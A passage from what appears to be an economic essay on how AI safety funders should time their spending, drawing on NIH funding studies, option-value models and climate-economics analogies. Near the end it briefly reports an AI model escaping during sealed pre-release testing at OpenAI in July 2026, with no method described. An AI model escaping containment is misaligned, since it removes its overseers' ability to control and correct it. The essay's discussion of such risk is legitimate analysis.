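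A drug can be connected to a grant without having needed it. The patents in the NIH data cite 14 publications on average, and a company might have managed without one of them. With an exponent of 0.44, a 40% cut in funding would reduce output by 20%, which is compatible with more than half of the drugs being linked to the grants that would be cut.

Researchers differ enormously in productivity. Bertolotti, Myers and Tham (2025) use a survey of how much researchers would pay for time, staff and other inputs to infer how productive they believe they are. The distribution is very skewed, and dividing the existing budget better could be worth billions of dollars. A safety funder that learned to spot the best people would get more from its first dollars, but its returns would then diminish faster, so two funders in the same field can have different exponents.

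### From a budget decision to a result

Medical research often takes a decade or more to become useful to companies. Only 20% of the NIH grants awarded between 1980 and 1985 had produced research cited in a patent ten years later. For grants from the early 1990s, the share was on track to reach almost 40%. Even after twenty years, fewer than 5% of grants had produced research cited in a patent for an approved drug.

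Fieldhouse and Mertens (2023), in *The Returns to Government R&D*, followed the whole sequence, starting from the decision to spend. They collected the research budgets that Congress approved for five large agencies from 1947 to 2019 and found 257 large changes. They read speeches, committee reports and newspapers to find the motive for each change. They set aside 46 changes that responded to the state of the economy, such as the 2009 stimulus. Most of the rest had long-term purposes, such as putting a man on the Moon. Because investors often notice a promising technology early, they also controlled for share prices in high-tech, manufacturing and health companies.

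After an increase in the budget for non-military research, the effects arrived in this order:

| Outcome | Time after the budget decision |
|---|---|
| Government research spending | Hardly changes for 18 months, peaks after about 6 years |
| Number of researchers | Higher after 3 to 8 years |
| New books on technology | Higher after 3 to 8 years |
| Patents, weighted by their value to investors | Higher after 7 to 13 years |
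| New doctorates in science and engineering | Higher from year 7 or 8 |
| Business productivity | Higher after 8 to 15 years |

Military research had no clear long-run effect on productivity, perhaps because much of it is secret. When the federal government increased non-military research funding, private companies also spent slightly more on research, at most 20 cents for each additional federal dollar. This is some evidence against the worry that other funders cut back when a large funder steps in.

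Fieldhouse and Mertens also report an elasticity of 0.11, which relates the productivity of American business to the government's accumulated stock of research. It can't be compared with Cook's exponent, which relates one year's new research to one year's spending.

A delay can make research worthless even when the exponent is high. If very capable AI has a 10% chance of arriving each year, a result that takes one year has a 90% chance of being ready in time, and one that takes seven years has a 48% chance. If the median arrival is instead two years away, those chances fall to 71% and 9%.

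### When the budget doubled

Between 1998 and 2003, the NIH budget rose from about $14 billion to $27 billion. *What If Congress Doubled R&D Spending on the Physical Sciences?* (Freeman and Van Reenen, 2009) puts the real increase at 66% after adjusting for the rising cost of medical research, and finds no clear evidence that scientific output rose as a result. *Is the NIH Budget Saturated?* (Sachs) reports that the number of publications from American labs kept growing at its earlier pace, though Sachs had expected it to jump with the budget.

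A 66% increase with no departure from the trend doesn't establish that the short-run exponent is near zero. Nobody knows how many papers would have appeared without the doubling, the papers may have improved, and some results would have come years later. Most scientists in the field believe the money sped up discovery.

Part of the money paid for more expensive projects. The number of standard project grants rose by only 19% between 1998 and 2003, and *National Institutes of Health research project grant inflation 1998 to 2021* reports that the average grant grew in real terms. When the supply of scientists can't grow quickly, extra money may raise their pay before it produces more research. Higher pay should attract more scientists, but that takes years.

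Then the growth stopped, and by 2007 the budget had lost 10.9% of its real value. The share of established scientists who won the grants they applied for fell from 35% in 2003 to 24% in 2006, and the share of newcomers from 21% to 15%. Labs had hired many young researchers during the boom, but the number of senior scientists running labs had barely changed, so the young researchers had few permanent posts to move into.

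Freeman and Van Reenen attribute the waste to adjustment costs, which are the costs of changing size, such as recruiting staff and setting up labs. They assume that setting up five labs at once is more than five times as disruptive as setting up one. If the adjustment cost rises with the square of each year's change, spreading the same increase over ten years instead of five halves the total adjustment cost. A coalition in Congress had proposed taking ten years.

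A returns exponent leaves out adjustment costs, because it makes research depend only on the current year's spending. It implies that a field receiving $100 million this year produces the same amount whether it received $90 million or $10 million last year. With adjustment costs, the field produces less after the jump from $10 million. A funder who expects to need a large field in 2028 therefore has a reason to start building it earlier, even if the early grants produce little research.

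### Paying scientists to change topic

A field can also grow by attracting established scientists from elsewhere. Myers (2019), in *Scientist Led or Mission Oriented*, studied NIH competitions that reserved $2–3 million for a narrow topic, such as brain tumours in children. He used scientists' decisions to enter or stay out to estimate how much money they would want to change direction. He estimated that a scientist would need to expect about $4 million, much more than a common NIH grant, to take on a project that differed by 30% from their earlier work.

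The American Economic Association's *Nudging science in new directions* (2020) reports that money influenced scientists' decisions to apply far less than the advertised topic's similarity to their existing work did. Being in the top 1% for similarity had about 100 times the effect of being at the 80th percentile.

Myers also compared winners with losers whose proposals were equally good but who faced different budget limits. The winners published more, and on the intended topic, but both effects faded after four to five years. A funder who wants people to stay in a field may have to keep paying them.

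These results suggest that returns diminish quickly when a funder tries to enlarge a narrow field. The first applicants already work on something similar, and each later one has to move further from their current research. But Myers (2020) found in *The Elasticity of Science* that targeted competitions seemed to attract more productive scientists, which may more than offset the extra cost.

Getting a younger person to change direction costs much less. EA Crux Project's *Field Building Analysis* puts the cost at $5,000 to $40,000 for each person whom training programmes move into AI safety. Myers's $4 million is at least a hundred times as much, but that ratio overstates the difference because the $4 million would also pay for years of research, while the training figure covers only the move. Many trainees also wanted to work on AI safety before they applied, so some would have entered the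 field without the programmes.

### What carries over from medicine

AI safety funders are at least as likely as the NIH to fund topics that already look promising. A few grantmakers watch a small field closely and can move money within months, whereas the NIH has to fund applications in order of rank. Comparisons between well-funded and poorly funded topics are therefore an even less reliable guide to the effect of funding in AI safety than in medicine.

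The adjustment problem also applies to AI safety, and is probably worse there. The NIH had trouble adjusting to a 66% increase over five years, and Coefficient's commitments may grow sixfold in two. Cutting them later would leave many newly trained people without work, as the end of the NIH doubling did.

Most of the measured delay does not apply to AI safety. A foundation needn't wait for Congress to approve funding. A new way of monitoring an AI system needs no clinical trial or patent, so an AI company could adopt it within weeks. But training people is still slow, and so is building an organisation that can supervise them.

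The exponent of 0.44 is harder to transfer to AI safety. The NIH turns down most applications, so a windfall goes to a lab with staff, equipment and a finished plan. AI safety has fewer such projects waiting, which points to a lower exponent in the first year or two. But it is also a much younger field, and important questions may have had no attention, which points to a higher one. A range of 0.1 to 0.6 seems reasonable for gradual growth, but the lower half is more plausible for a sixfold jump within two years.

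### Growth of the AI safety field

According to an informal count, the equivalent of about 300 people worked full-time on technical AI safety research in 2022, and about 600 in 2025. In 2025, another 500 worked on non-technical questions such as policy, up from 100. A curve fitted to the technical headcount grows by 21% a year. One reader of the count estimated that the number of people making AI more capable was growing by 30–40% a year.

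The number of safety papers has grown much faster. A separate count includes 9 from 2019 and 954 from 2026. Dedicated safety organisations or funders contributed to 5 of the 9 and 150 of the 954.

Funding figures are less consistent. EA Crux Project puts all philanthropic funding for 2024 at $110–130 million, less than Coefficient alone committed that year to a somewhat broader category. If funding grew 1.6-fold a year throughout, as it has recently, a naive comparison gives a different exponent for each measure of output:

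| Measure | Growth per year | Apparent exponent |
|---|---|---|
| Technical researchers | 21% | 0.4 |
| Papers involving dedicated safety organisations or funders | 63% | 1.0 |
| All safety papers | 95% | 1.4 |

None of these is an estimate of η. Advances in AI gave funders a reason to spend more and researchers a reason to enter the field, so money and output would have grown together even if the spending had no effect on research. The growth rates for papers are also measured from a very small number in 2019. An exponent above one would mean that each dollar buys more research than the last. It is much more likely that many authors entered the field without being paid to.

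The share of papers from dedicated organisations has fallen from over half to 16%, which favours treating much of the research as independent of safety spending. But some researchers elsewhere may be working on problems that earlier grants made respectable, or may have trained in programmes that philanthropists paid for. Coefficient appears in the acknowledgments of 120 papers, and the next most acknowledged philanthropic funder in 10. These counts cover only direct funding of papers, so they miss any role funders had in drawing authors into the field.

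Even a perfect count of papers would not measure the reduction in risk. A paper may repeat known results, address a danger that never arises, or never reach anyone who builds AI. Researchers may also relabel their existing work as safety research once safety becomes fashionable. How much good a useful paper does also depends on how much the field already knows. The problem is milder in medicine, where economists can at least trace an approved drug back to the research behind it.

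A large safety funder could get better evidence by copying the NIH comparison. It would score its applications, choose at random among those close to the cutoff, and follow the funded and unfunded applicants for several years. Recording whether AI companies adopted a method, and whether it worked when they did, would be more useful than counting papers.

### Replacing researchers with computing power

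Much of the evidence for a low exponent comes from the shortage of people. Computing power might relieve that shortage by running AI systems that do research or by allowing more experiments.

The elasticity of substitution, σ, measures how easily a lab can substitute computing power for researchers, or the reverse. If σ is above one, a lab can make up for a shortage of either with more of the other. If σ is zero, it needs the two in fixed proportions. An informal analysis estimated σ from the spending of OpenAI, Anthropic, DeepMind and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024, by comparing changes in their mix of staff and computing power with changes in the price of each.

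The answer depended on how the analysts measured computing power. When they counted raw calculations, they found a σ of 2.6, which means researchers and computing power are good substitutes. When they counted how many experiments a company could run at the scale of its largest models, they found a σ of −0.1. A negative value is impossible in the model, but zero is well within the margin of error. Suppose that researchers and computing power matter equally at first, and AI then multiplies research labour by ten while computing power stays the same. Research speeds up 4.6-fold if σ is 2.6 and not at all if σ is zero.

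The analysts leaned towards the second estimate but gave it little weight because the data covered four companies and involved a lot of guesswork. For instance, they applied OpenAI's 2024 ratio of research to training compute to every company and year. Readers also pointed out that better software can make experiments cheaper, which would loosen the limit. The companies were also mostly trying to make AI more capable, and safety research that needs only small models, or mainly careful thought, may depend less on large experiments.

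If σ were high, a donor could buy computing power when experienced staff were unavailable, which would raise the exponent towards one and shorten the delay. If σ were low, AI labour would soon stop adding anything without computing power for experiments. The donor would then have to buy both, and the price of the experiments would limit what the money achieved.

### AI systems as researchers

The economist Benjamin Jones (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence in Research and Development*, models what AI does to research per dollar. (The safety budget of 15.8% of GDP came from a different Jones.) He divides research into tasks, of which AI can do a share γ. Let C be AI's cost advantage on those tasks, so that a C of 10 means it does the same work for a tenth of the price. Compared with using people for everything, a dollar then buys more progress by a factor of

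[γ · C^(−b) + (1 − γ)]^(−1/b).

The constant b lies between zero and one and measures how badly slow tasks hold up the rest, with one the worst case. If b is 0.5, the factors are:

| AI's cost advantage | AI does half the tasks | AI does 90% of the tasks |
|---|---|---|
| 10 times | 2.3 | 6.8 |
| 100 times | 3.3 | 28 |
| Unlimited | 4 | 100 |

If AI can do only half of the tasks in research, making it cheaper soon stops helping, because people still have to do the other half. Extending AI to more tasks helps far more. If b is one, even free AI labour for half the tasks only doubles the speed of research.

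In this model a lab can hire as many people as it likes at the going wage, so its progress is proportional to its budget and the exponent is one with or without AI. AI makes each dollar more productive, which is the exogenous gain that patient donors hope for. Whether it also raises the exponent for a whole field depends on which tasks are left to people. If AI takes over the work held back by a shortage of experienced safety researchers, returns diminish more slowly. If the remaining tasks still need those researchers, for example to decide which results to trust, extra money soon buys only more of what AI already does cheaply. The exponent then falls towards zero, even though the field produces much more than before.

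The delay changes similarly. AI can write code and analyse results quickly, but a project still has to wait for long training runs and for a company to decide to trust a new method. Benjamin Jones proposes using AI benchmarks to estimate the inputs to his model. For safety research, testing whether an AI system can complete an experiment gives evidence about γ, but not about how much the remaining tasks slow the whole project. Timing whole projects with and without AI would measure this slowdown, and repeating the comparison at several budgets would show whether the exponent had changed.

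## Whether funders learn by waiting or by spending

The returns exponent doesn't include what a funder learns from research about where to spend next. If these lessons come with time, a funder who keeps money in reserve can act on them, a benefit economists call the option value of waiting. But if they come only from funded work, no one learns them when every funder in the field waits.

### The price of a year's learning

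In an online essay, several writers urged people who plan to donate some of their shares in AI companies to sell now and give away most of the proceeds. One reader objected that donors will be wiser in a year and may regret what they give today. The year before, this reader had put a good part of their wealth into a donor-advised fund, an account that can pay only tax-deductible nonprofits, and now thought the best opportunities were outside that group.

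Another reader drew the opposite lesson from the same story, arguing that paying into the fund had postponed the choice. A donor who had tried to use the money well that year might have learned more and noticed that political donations were a good opportunity. A further reply was that people become wiser mainly through the work they do in the meantime, so more spending gives them more work to learn from. Other funders learn from that work too, especially in new areas they still doubt.

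One participant estimated the value of a year's learning, using numbers he called fake. A dollar for his favourite project now is worth as much to him as $1.70 for the same project in a year. But he may find a much better project during the year, so $1.40 in a year that he can give to anything is worth as much to him as $1.70 that must go to his current favourite. He should therefore wait if he expects his money to grow by more than 40% over the year, instead of the 70% he would need if he learned nothing.

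In this example, learning makes each later dollar 1.21 times as valuable (1.7/1.4). The 40% figure assumes that the donor gets this whole 21% gain just by waiting. If half of the gain depends on spending and nobody spends, learning makes a later dollar only 10.7% more valuable, and the money has to grow by 54% (1.7/1.107 ≈ 1.54) before saving everything beats giving everything.

A funder can also spend part of the budget and apply the lessons to the rest. Let s be the share spent this year and R the factor by which savings grow, and suppose that the part of learning that depends on spending is proportional to s. Measured in dollars given next year to today's favourite project, each dollar of the budget is worth

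1.7 · s + (1 − s) · R · (1.107 + 0.107 · s).

The first dollars spent are the most valuable, because what the funder learns from them improves the use of nearly the whole budget. Saving everything is therefore best only if the money grows by more than 70%, the same threshold as with no learning. If it grows by 50%, the best plan is to spend 62% and save the rest, but a funder who thought all learning came with time would save everything.

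| Share of learning that depends on spending | Growth needed for saving everything to beat giving everything | Growth needed for saving everything to beat every split |
|---|---|---|
| None | 40% | 40% |
| Half | 54% | 70% |
| All | 70% | 116% |

Some donors expect returns in this range. In the same discussion, a reader calculated that a mix of Google, Nvidia and TSMC shares, half of it bought with borrowed money, had returned about 64% a year. The reader admitted the examples were somewhat cherry-picked. At a 64% return, the funder should spend nothing this year if all learning comes with time, 17% of the budget if half of the learning depends on spending, and 59% if all of it does. At the 5% real return that Dickens assumes, the funder should give everything now in all three cases, so the dispute about learning wouldn't affect the timing.

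These shares leave out diminishing returns within a year, which would favour splitting the budget in every case.

A small donor produces very little of the field's learning, so the 40% figure applies to them if they count only the lessons for their own later grants. But if the people they fund publish what they learn, a dollar from a small donor improves everyone's savings as much as a dollar from a large one. A small donor who cares about the field's total impact should then use the same thresholds as a large funder.

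Another participant pointed out that donors will know most in the last year before transformative AI, when money can do the least. The argument that donors learn by waiting would, on its own, justify waiting until it was too late. One reader suggested that donors list the questions whose answers would radically change their strategy, and then fund projects that could answer them.

Some knowledge is also specific to one funder. A commenter on the Founders Pledge study noted that its two kinds of learning concern what humanity knows, and that an individual philanthropist may be far behind. Philanthropists also need to learn about themselves, such as how good they are at a certain kind of work. Giving in a field forces them to keep up with it, and helps them get experts' time and hire good grantmakers. A funder who only invests may find in ten years that the field has learned a great deal that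 nobody on its staff can use.

### Difficulty and outside prices

*Investments of Uncertain Cost* (Pindyck 1992) formalizes this disagreement. It covers projects that take time to complete and whose costs the investor can't recover, such as nuclear power plants and new drugs. Technical uncertainty is about how much time, effort and material a project will need, and the investor resolves it only by doing the work. Input cost uncertainty is about prices and regulations, which change whether or not the investor acts.

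His example of technical uncertainty is a project worth $2.80 when complete. The first phase costs $1 and has a 50% chance of finishing the project. Otherwise, the project needs a second phase costing $4. An investor committed to finishing would face an expected cost of $3 and an expected loss of 20 cents. An investor who gives up if the second phase is needed pays $1 for a 50% chance of $2.80, an expected gain of 40 cents. Starting is therefore worthwhile, and waiting would not reveal whether the second phase is needed.

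His example for outside prices is a project that is worth $3.20 and costs $3 today. Next year it will cost either $2 or $4, with equal odds. Investing now gains 20 cents. An investor who waits will go ahead only if the cost falls, which gives a 50% chance of gaining $1.20, or 60 cents on average. Waiting is better even though the project is already profitable.

Pindyck combines both kinds of uncertainty in one equation. Let K be the expected cost of finishing the project and I the rate of spending:

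dK = −I · dt + β · √(I · K) · dz + γ · K · dw.

The terms dz and dw are independent random shocks. The constant β sets the amount of technical uncertainty, and γ sets the amount of outside uncertainty. If I is zero, the technical shock disappears, so an investor who spends nothing gets no information about the difficulty, but the outside shock continues at the same strength.

The investor should go ahead if K is below a critical value. If the only uncertainty is technical and the interest rate is zero, that value is (1 + β²/2) · V, where V is the value of the completed project. When β is 1, the standard deviation of the total cost equals the expected cost, and starting makes sense even if the expected cost is almost 50% above V. The next table gives Pindyck's critical costs for a project worth 10, with interest at 5% and spending of at most 2 a year.

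| Technical uncertainty | Outside costs fixed | Outside costs vary by 20% a year | Outside costs vary by 50% a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 8.9 | 4.9 | 2.3 |
| β = 0.5 | 10.2 | 5.6 | 2.5 |
| β = 1 | 13.8 | 7.6 | 3.4 |

Outside uncertainty has the stronger effect in this table. Pindyck concludes that uncertainty will discourage many investments, particularly large industrial projects. He makes an exception for research and development, where β could easily exceed 1.

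Pindyck's main case is American nuclear power in 1982. A kilowatt of capacity was worth about $2,000, and its expected cost averaged $1,435. Without uncertainty, building made sense at any cost up to $1,550. But regulators kept changing the requirements, which made costs uncertain. At the high end of Pindyck's estimates for this outside uncertainty, the limit fell to about $870, low enough to justify stopping work on plants that were 40% complete.

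AI safety funders face both kinds of uncertainty. Whether interpretability can reveal that a model is deceiving its operators is a technical question that only research can answer. The future rental price of chips, other donors' budgets and the content of AI laws are mostly outside questions for a research funder. A funder might therefore start an interpretability project now but delay a project that is useful only if a particular law passes.

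Pindyck's investor loses only interest by waiting, but a safety funder may run out of time. In his price example, the price moves by a third, so waiting is still better unless the chance of losing the opportunity during the year exceeds two thirds. If the price could move only to $2.75 or $3.25, waiting would be worth 22.5 cents instead of 60, and an 11% chance of losing the opportunity would make investing now better. If very capable AI has a 10% chance of arriving each year, waiting to learn about prices is worthwhile only if they are likely to change a lot.

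Opportunities can also disappear because somebody else takes them. *Front-Load Giving Because of Anthropic Donors?* describes its writer's regret at not giving more to 80,000 Hours, a career advice nonprofit, before Coefficient Giving began funding it.

The option to wait is worth less if the money isn't available when new information arrives. Employees often can't sell private shares when they want to, and a donor-advised fund rules out some of the uses a donor might discover. The essay on share donations therefore recommends that donors who are unsure when to give sell private shares when they can, and hold public ones such as Nvidia and Google if they still want to bet on AI. It also argues that AI shares will probably rise most if very capable AI comes early. Donors would then have the most money in the scenario that gave them the least time to use what they had learned.

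A funder can sometimes resolve technical uncertainty without spending its own money, if another funder tries the approach first and publishes the result. In Pindyck's two-phase example, a funder that had seen the result of a similar project would start only if one phase was enough, which would raise its expected gain from 40 cents to 90 cents. Each funder would rather go second, so funders can free-ride on information as well as on finished research.

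### How much a better forecast is worth

The arrival date of AGI is largely independent of safety funders' spending. In *How important are accurate AI timelines for the optimal spending schedule*, Cook (2022) used the models he had built with Corlouer to calculate the value of a better estimate of that date. He compared a forecast with a median of 2027 to a Metaculus forecast with a median of 2039.

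If a funder went from being almost certain of the later forecast to being almost certain of the earlier one, changing its spending schedule to match would raise its objective by about 40%. If its belief changed in the opposite direction, adjusting the schedule would raise the objective by about 20%. The exact figures for problems of medium difficulty were 35% and 20% in the model of money, and 45% and 18% in the model of capacity.

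Cook writes that people who are wrongly confident of an early date can gain the most, especially if the problem is hard, but the 40% figure is for people who wrongly expected a late one. He was also less confident in these results than in his earlier ones. The size of the gains is therefore more credible than the claim about which mistake is worse.

Small changes in belief mattered very little. A funder who moved from 40% to 60% confidence in the early forecast gained almost nothing by changing its schedule. This is expected because small adjustments near the best schedule hardly affect the result, and the loss from a wrong belief grows roughly with the square of the error. If changing the schedule after a complete reversal of belief gains 40%, changing it after a shift of 20 percentage points gains about 1.6%, and after a shift of 10 points about 0.4%. The rule is only approximate, because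 in Cook's model a small rise in confidence can sometimes move a lot of spending to earlier years.

Information also has no value if it can't change what the funder does. In 2022, funders were spending less than even the later forecast justified, so Cook thought a small increase in spending was right whichever forecast a funder believed.

The calculation takes the funder's change of belief as given, and no equation connects it to spending on forecasting research. The results therefore show what knowledge is worth once the funder has it, but not how much of it a grant would buy. An appendix compares the time somebody spends thinking about arrival dates with the work they could have done instead, but it doesn't assume that the thinking includes new research.

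An example from that appendix allows a rough estimate of a study's value. A person starts with 60% confidence in the early forecast. The study has a 25% chance of leaving that confidence unchanged, a 25% chance of lowering it to 20%, and a 50% chance of raising it to 80%. Under the square rule, with 40% for a complete reversal, the study raises the objective by about 2.4% on average. In Cook and Corlouer's test of different fund sizes, losing about 5% of the money would lower the objective by about as much as the study raises it. A funder who controls the whole budget could therefore pay up to roughly 5% of it for such a study. The study would be worth much less if the same evidence would arrive anyway before the next big spending decision.

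### Learning about the dangers of AI

Economists have also modelled how society finds out whether AI is dangerous, and their advice on how fast to adopt it depends on where the knowledge comes from. In Acemoglu and Lensman (2024), in *Regulating Transformative Technologies*, it comes with time. Each sector of the economy can switch from an old technology to a new one that improves faster. The new technology may lead to a disaster, after which some sectors can't switch back. If μ is the probability that there will be a disaster, and λ is the yearly rate at which a disaster would arrive if there is going to be one, then each year without a disaster lowers μ:

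dμ/dt = −λ · μ · (1 − μ).

In their numerical example, μ starts at 20% and λ is 5% a year. If no disaster happens, μ falls to 13% after ten years, 8% after twenty and 3% after forty. The best plan is to adopt the new technology slowly at first and faster later. If the old technology improves by 2% a year, full adoption takes about 40 years when the new one improves by 2.6% a year, and almost 60 years when it improves by 3.8%. Faster improvement justifies more delay because the possible damage grows with the technology's power, and because a short delay gives up little compared with the long-run gain.

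In Acemoglu and Lensman's model, society learns just as quickly if nobody uses the new technology. They assume this for simplicity, and argue that people can gradually recognise many possible misuses without widespread adoption. They leave experiments, such as trying the technology in a few sectors, for future work.

Gans (2024) makes the opposite assumption in *How Learning About Harms Impacts the Optimal Rate of Artificial Intelligence Adoption*. In his two-period model, if AI is harmful, the probability of finding out in the first period equals the share of the economy that adopts it, so a society that adopts no AI learns nothing.

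Suppose that full adoption of AI brings a benefit of 10 in each period, but there is a 35% chance that AI is harmful and also causes damage of 30 in each period. Adopting AI then loses society 0.5 per period on average, so society should not adopt it if it can't learn whether AI is harmful. If society learns by adopting and can reverse the decision, it should adopt fully at once. It loses 0.5 on average in the first period and then knows whether AI is harmful. There is a 65% chance that AI is harmless and society keeps the benefit of 10 in the second period, so the total expected gain is 0.65 × 10 − 0.5 = 6.

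If adoption is irreversible, the best first step in the same example is to adopt AI in about 46% of the economy, and the expected gain falls to about 1. If time alone had a 50% chance of revealing any harm, society should adopt no AI in the first period, then adopt it everywhere in the second unless it had learned of harm. The gain would then be 3.

The next table gives Gans's general results on how first-period adoption compares with adoption in a society that can't learn. An optimist here is someone who would adopt AI on present knowledge, and a pessimist is someone who would not.

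| Source of learning | Adoption can be reversed | Adoption is irreversible |
|---|---|---|
| Adoption | Adopt more | Optimists adopt less, pessimists may adopt more |
| Time | No change | Optimists adopt less, pessimists don't change |

Which assumption is more realistic depends on the harm. Gans thinks that laboratory tests work well when the thing tested behaves the same way outside the laboratory, as many drugs and building materials do, but less well when people change their behaviour in response to the technology. Economic Policy's *Learning about potential harms from artificial intelligence*, a summary of his argument, gives examples of effects that are hard to assess without real use: the costs of misinformation, disruption to education and the replacement of workers.

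In Gans's model, safety research that reduces the damage also reduces the value of learning by adoption, because a mistake does less harm. In the reversible example, if research lowers the damage from 30 to 25, the gain from learning falls from 6 to 5.25. Research that reduces damage can therefore partly replace research that provides information.

In *Technology Speed Limits*, Koh and Sanguanmoo (2026) model a society that learns both by scaling up a technology and by letting time pass. How much it learns from one can depend on the other. For example, a side effect may appear only after a technology has been in wide use for some time, so neither a short, large trial nor a long wait without deployment would reveal it.

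Their regulator knows that the company is more willing than society to take risks, but not how it learns or exactly what it wants. They prove that the regulator gets the best worst-case result from an adaptive speed limit. This is a cap on how far the company may scale up in each period, which the regulator revises as evidence arrives. Below the cap, the company pays no tax or penalty. It may choose to go more slowly to keep its option value, and society then does at least as well as if the regulator had controlled the technology directly. When the technology has a finite number of possible levels, the adaptive speed limit is also the only policy that both achieves this worst-case result and never gives the regulator a reason to abandon it later.

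Koh and Sanguanmoo suggest modeling safety research as a chance that a dangerous technology becomes safe. That chance depends on time and on the technology's scale, and is no higher at larger scales. Waiting then gives researchers time to make the technology safer as well as to learn whether it is dangerous. The model does not include spending on safety research, so a funder who used it would be treating research progress as unaffected by spending. In Gan's model, by contrast, part of the learning depends on the safety budget.

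### Deployment and funded research

Companies and governments, not safety funders, decide how quickly the economy adopts AI, and customers pay for most of that adoption. Even if Gans is right that society learns about harms only through adoption, a funder gains that knowledge as time passes, whether or not it makes any grants. This learning can therefore be exogenous for a foundation even when it is endogenous for a regulator, which can influence adoption.

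The losses also fall on different people. A foundation loses its money when it pays for a study that finds nothing, but users and the public suffer the damage when society learns by deploying a harmful system. *Regulating Artificial Intelligence* (Guerreiro, Rebelo and Teles, 2026) examines an intermediate method in which a regulator can require a trial in a restricted setting, called a sandbox, before deciding whether to allow public release. Such a trial exposes fewer people but may miss effects that appear only when millions of people use a system.

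Learning by deployment is least suitable for a permanent loss of human control. Gans's case for faster adoption is strongest when society can observe harm and then reverse course, but nobody can use the lesson if the first clear sign is the catastrophe itself. If the danger comes only from models more capable than those in use, years of safe deployment are also weaker evidence than Acemoglu and Lensman's equation implies. Researchers can look for early signs of danger by testing a stronger model in a sealed environment before release, although the escape at OpenAI in July 2026 happened during this kind of testing.

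Deployment can also produce evidence that nobody understands until researchers study it, as with the escape at OpenAI, which outside researchers investigated. Training people to interpret such evidence takes longer than an investigation, so a funder who wants to learn from it has to support them before an incident happens.

Funders disagree about how much of this work would happen without them. A reader of the essay on share donations questioned whether METR's evaluations add much, since AI companies already test their own models and other organisations and government agencies work on evaluations too. If METR's evaluations add little, a funder could save its money and still get most of the information. The investigation at OpenAI suggests that independent researchers do add something, but they could investigate only because the company gave them access.

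## What errors the wrong assumption causes, and how large they are

Funders who disagree about how much research would happen without them will plan different spending schedules. A two-period calculation shows how much the schedules can differ and how much a funder loses by following the wrong one.

### A budget for two periods

A funder has a budget of 1 and spends a share x of it in the first period. The rest earns 20%, and the funder spends it in the second period. Research output is the square root of spending (a returns exponent of 0.5), and A is the productivity of research in the second period relative to the first. Total output is

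√x + A · √(1.2 · (1 − x)).

Suppose A is 1.5 whatever the funder does, for example because AI companies release better research tools. The best first-period share is then 1/(1 + 1.2 · A²), or 27%, and total output is 1.92.

Now suppose that early research makes later research more productive, with A = 1 + √x. A funder who spends a quarter of the budget early still gets an A of 1.5, so a forecaster who had only seen that plan could not tell the two cases apart. But the best share to spend early is now about 48%.

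If A depends on early spending and the funder follows the 27% plan, output is 1.94 instead of 2.03, a loss of about 4%. If A is fixed and the funder follows the 48% plan, output is 1.88 instead of 1.92, a loss of about 2%. These losses are small given that the 48% plan spends almost 80% more in the first period than the 27% plan. As in Cook's comparison of AGI forecasts, small departures from the best schedule make very little difference. A funder who spent 38% when 48% was best would lose only 1% of output.

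The mistake is also hard to notice. When A depends on early spending, the 27% plan produces an A of 1.52, so the forecast of 1.5 looks accurate, and updating it would hardly change the plan. The funder is wrong about what A would have been under a different schedule, which nobody observes.

The loss grows quickly as the link between early spending and later productivity gets stronger. Every formula in the table gives an A of 1.5 when the funder spends a quarter of the budget early.

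| Productivity in the second period, A | Best first-period share | Loss from spending 27% | Loss from spending 48% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 | 27% | None | 2.4% |
| 1.25 + 0.5 · √x | 41% | 1.5% | 0.4% |
| 1 + √x | 48% | 4.3% | None |
| 0.5 + 2 · √x | 56% | 10.8% | 0.7% |

In this example, the funder risks more by treating progress as given than by treating it as a result of the spending. A funder who gives equal odds to A = 1.5 and A = 1 + √x should plan for their average, 1.25 + 0.5 · √x, and spend 41% early. That plan loses 1% if A turns out to be fixed and 0.5% if it depends on the spending.

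A lower returns exponent makes all these errors smaller. If the exponent is 0.3, both for research and for its effect on A, and A is still 1.5 when the funder spends a quarter of the budget early, the best shares are 34% and 49%. Following the wrong plan then loses 1.4% or 1%.

### Too little early spending, or too much

A funder who takes A as given, as in the 27% plan, undervalues early spending by leaving out its effect on later research. Under that plan, with A = 1 + √x, a little more early spending would add 0.96 units of research per dollar directly and another 0.90 by making later research more productive, but the funder counts only the 0.96. If early work instead used up the easy problems, A would fall as x rose, and the funder would overvalue early spending.

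The 48% plan overvalues early spending when the progress would have come anyway. Funders can easily make this error when they learn from past trends. Suppose the cost of a technology falls by 3% a year for reasons unrelated to production, while the total amount ever produced grows by 10% a year. A modeller who credits the whole fall to production will conclude that each doubling of the total cuts the cost by 20%, even though production has no effect on it. Nordhaus (2014), in *The Perils of the Learning Model for Modeling Endogenous Technological Change*, warns that putting such learning curves into climate policy models raises "major potential problems".

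### Counting the same spending twice

A forecast can also include the effects of the spending that the funder is trying to evaluate. Suppose a forecaster expects A to be 1.5 because the funder has always spent a quarter of its budget early. The funder uses this number to calculate what its output would be if it saved everything, and gets 1.64 units. But without early research, A would be 1 and the output would be 1.10 units.

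A funder that adds its own contribution to the same forecast makes the opposite error. If it takes 1.5 as the background level and plans with A = 1.5 + √x, it spends 39% early and expects 2.44 units of research but gets 2.01. The schedule is less than 1% worse than the best one, but the funder expects 21% more research than it will have, and may therefore decide that safety needs no more money.

The number of technical safety researchers has grown 21% a year, partly because of Coefficient Giving's past grants. If Coefficient Giving assumed this growth would continue without its funding, and then added the researchers it planned to fund, it would count many of its grantees twice.

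Climate modellers have had the same problem. Popp (2003), in *ENTICE*, added energy research to a climate model by the economist William Nordhaus, in which the carbon needed per unit of output falls over time. Nordhaus had set the rate of that decline from historical data, which already reflected past energy research. Popp removed only part of this trend, because it also reflected other changes, such as the switch from coal to gas. In his tests, the size of the part he kept did not affect the estimated benefit of extra research, because it changed the cases with and without the extra research equally.

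He also criticises an earlier simulation in which cheaper alternative fuels reduced projected warming from 3–6°C to 1–2°C. The simulation assumed that those fuels would keep improving at their historical rate. But much of the development of solar energy happened when energy prices were high in the late 1970s, so that rate was unlikely to continue without a policy that encouraged it. In a later model, *ENTICE-BR*, Popp (2006) found that adding an alternative energy source made people better off even without a climate policy. A modeller who left this gain out of the baseline would wrongly credit it to the policy.

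### Decades of comparison in climate economics

Climate economists use integrated assessment models, which combine an economy with a simple climate, to work out how fast the world should cut emissions. Cutting emissions gets cheaper as technology improves. In some models the cost falls with time alone, while in others it falls through research and development (R&D) or learning by doing, in which each wind turbine installed makes the next one cheaper.

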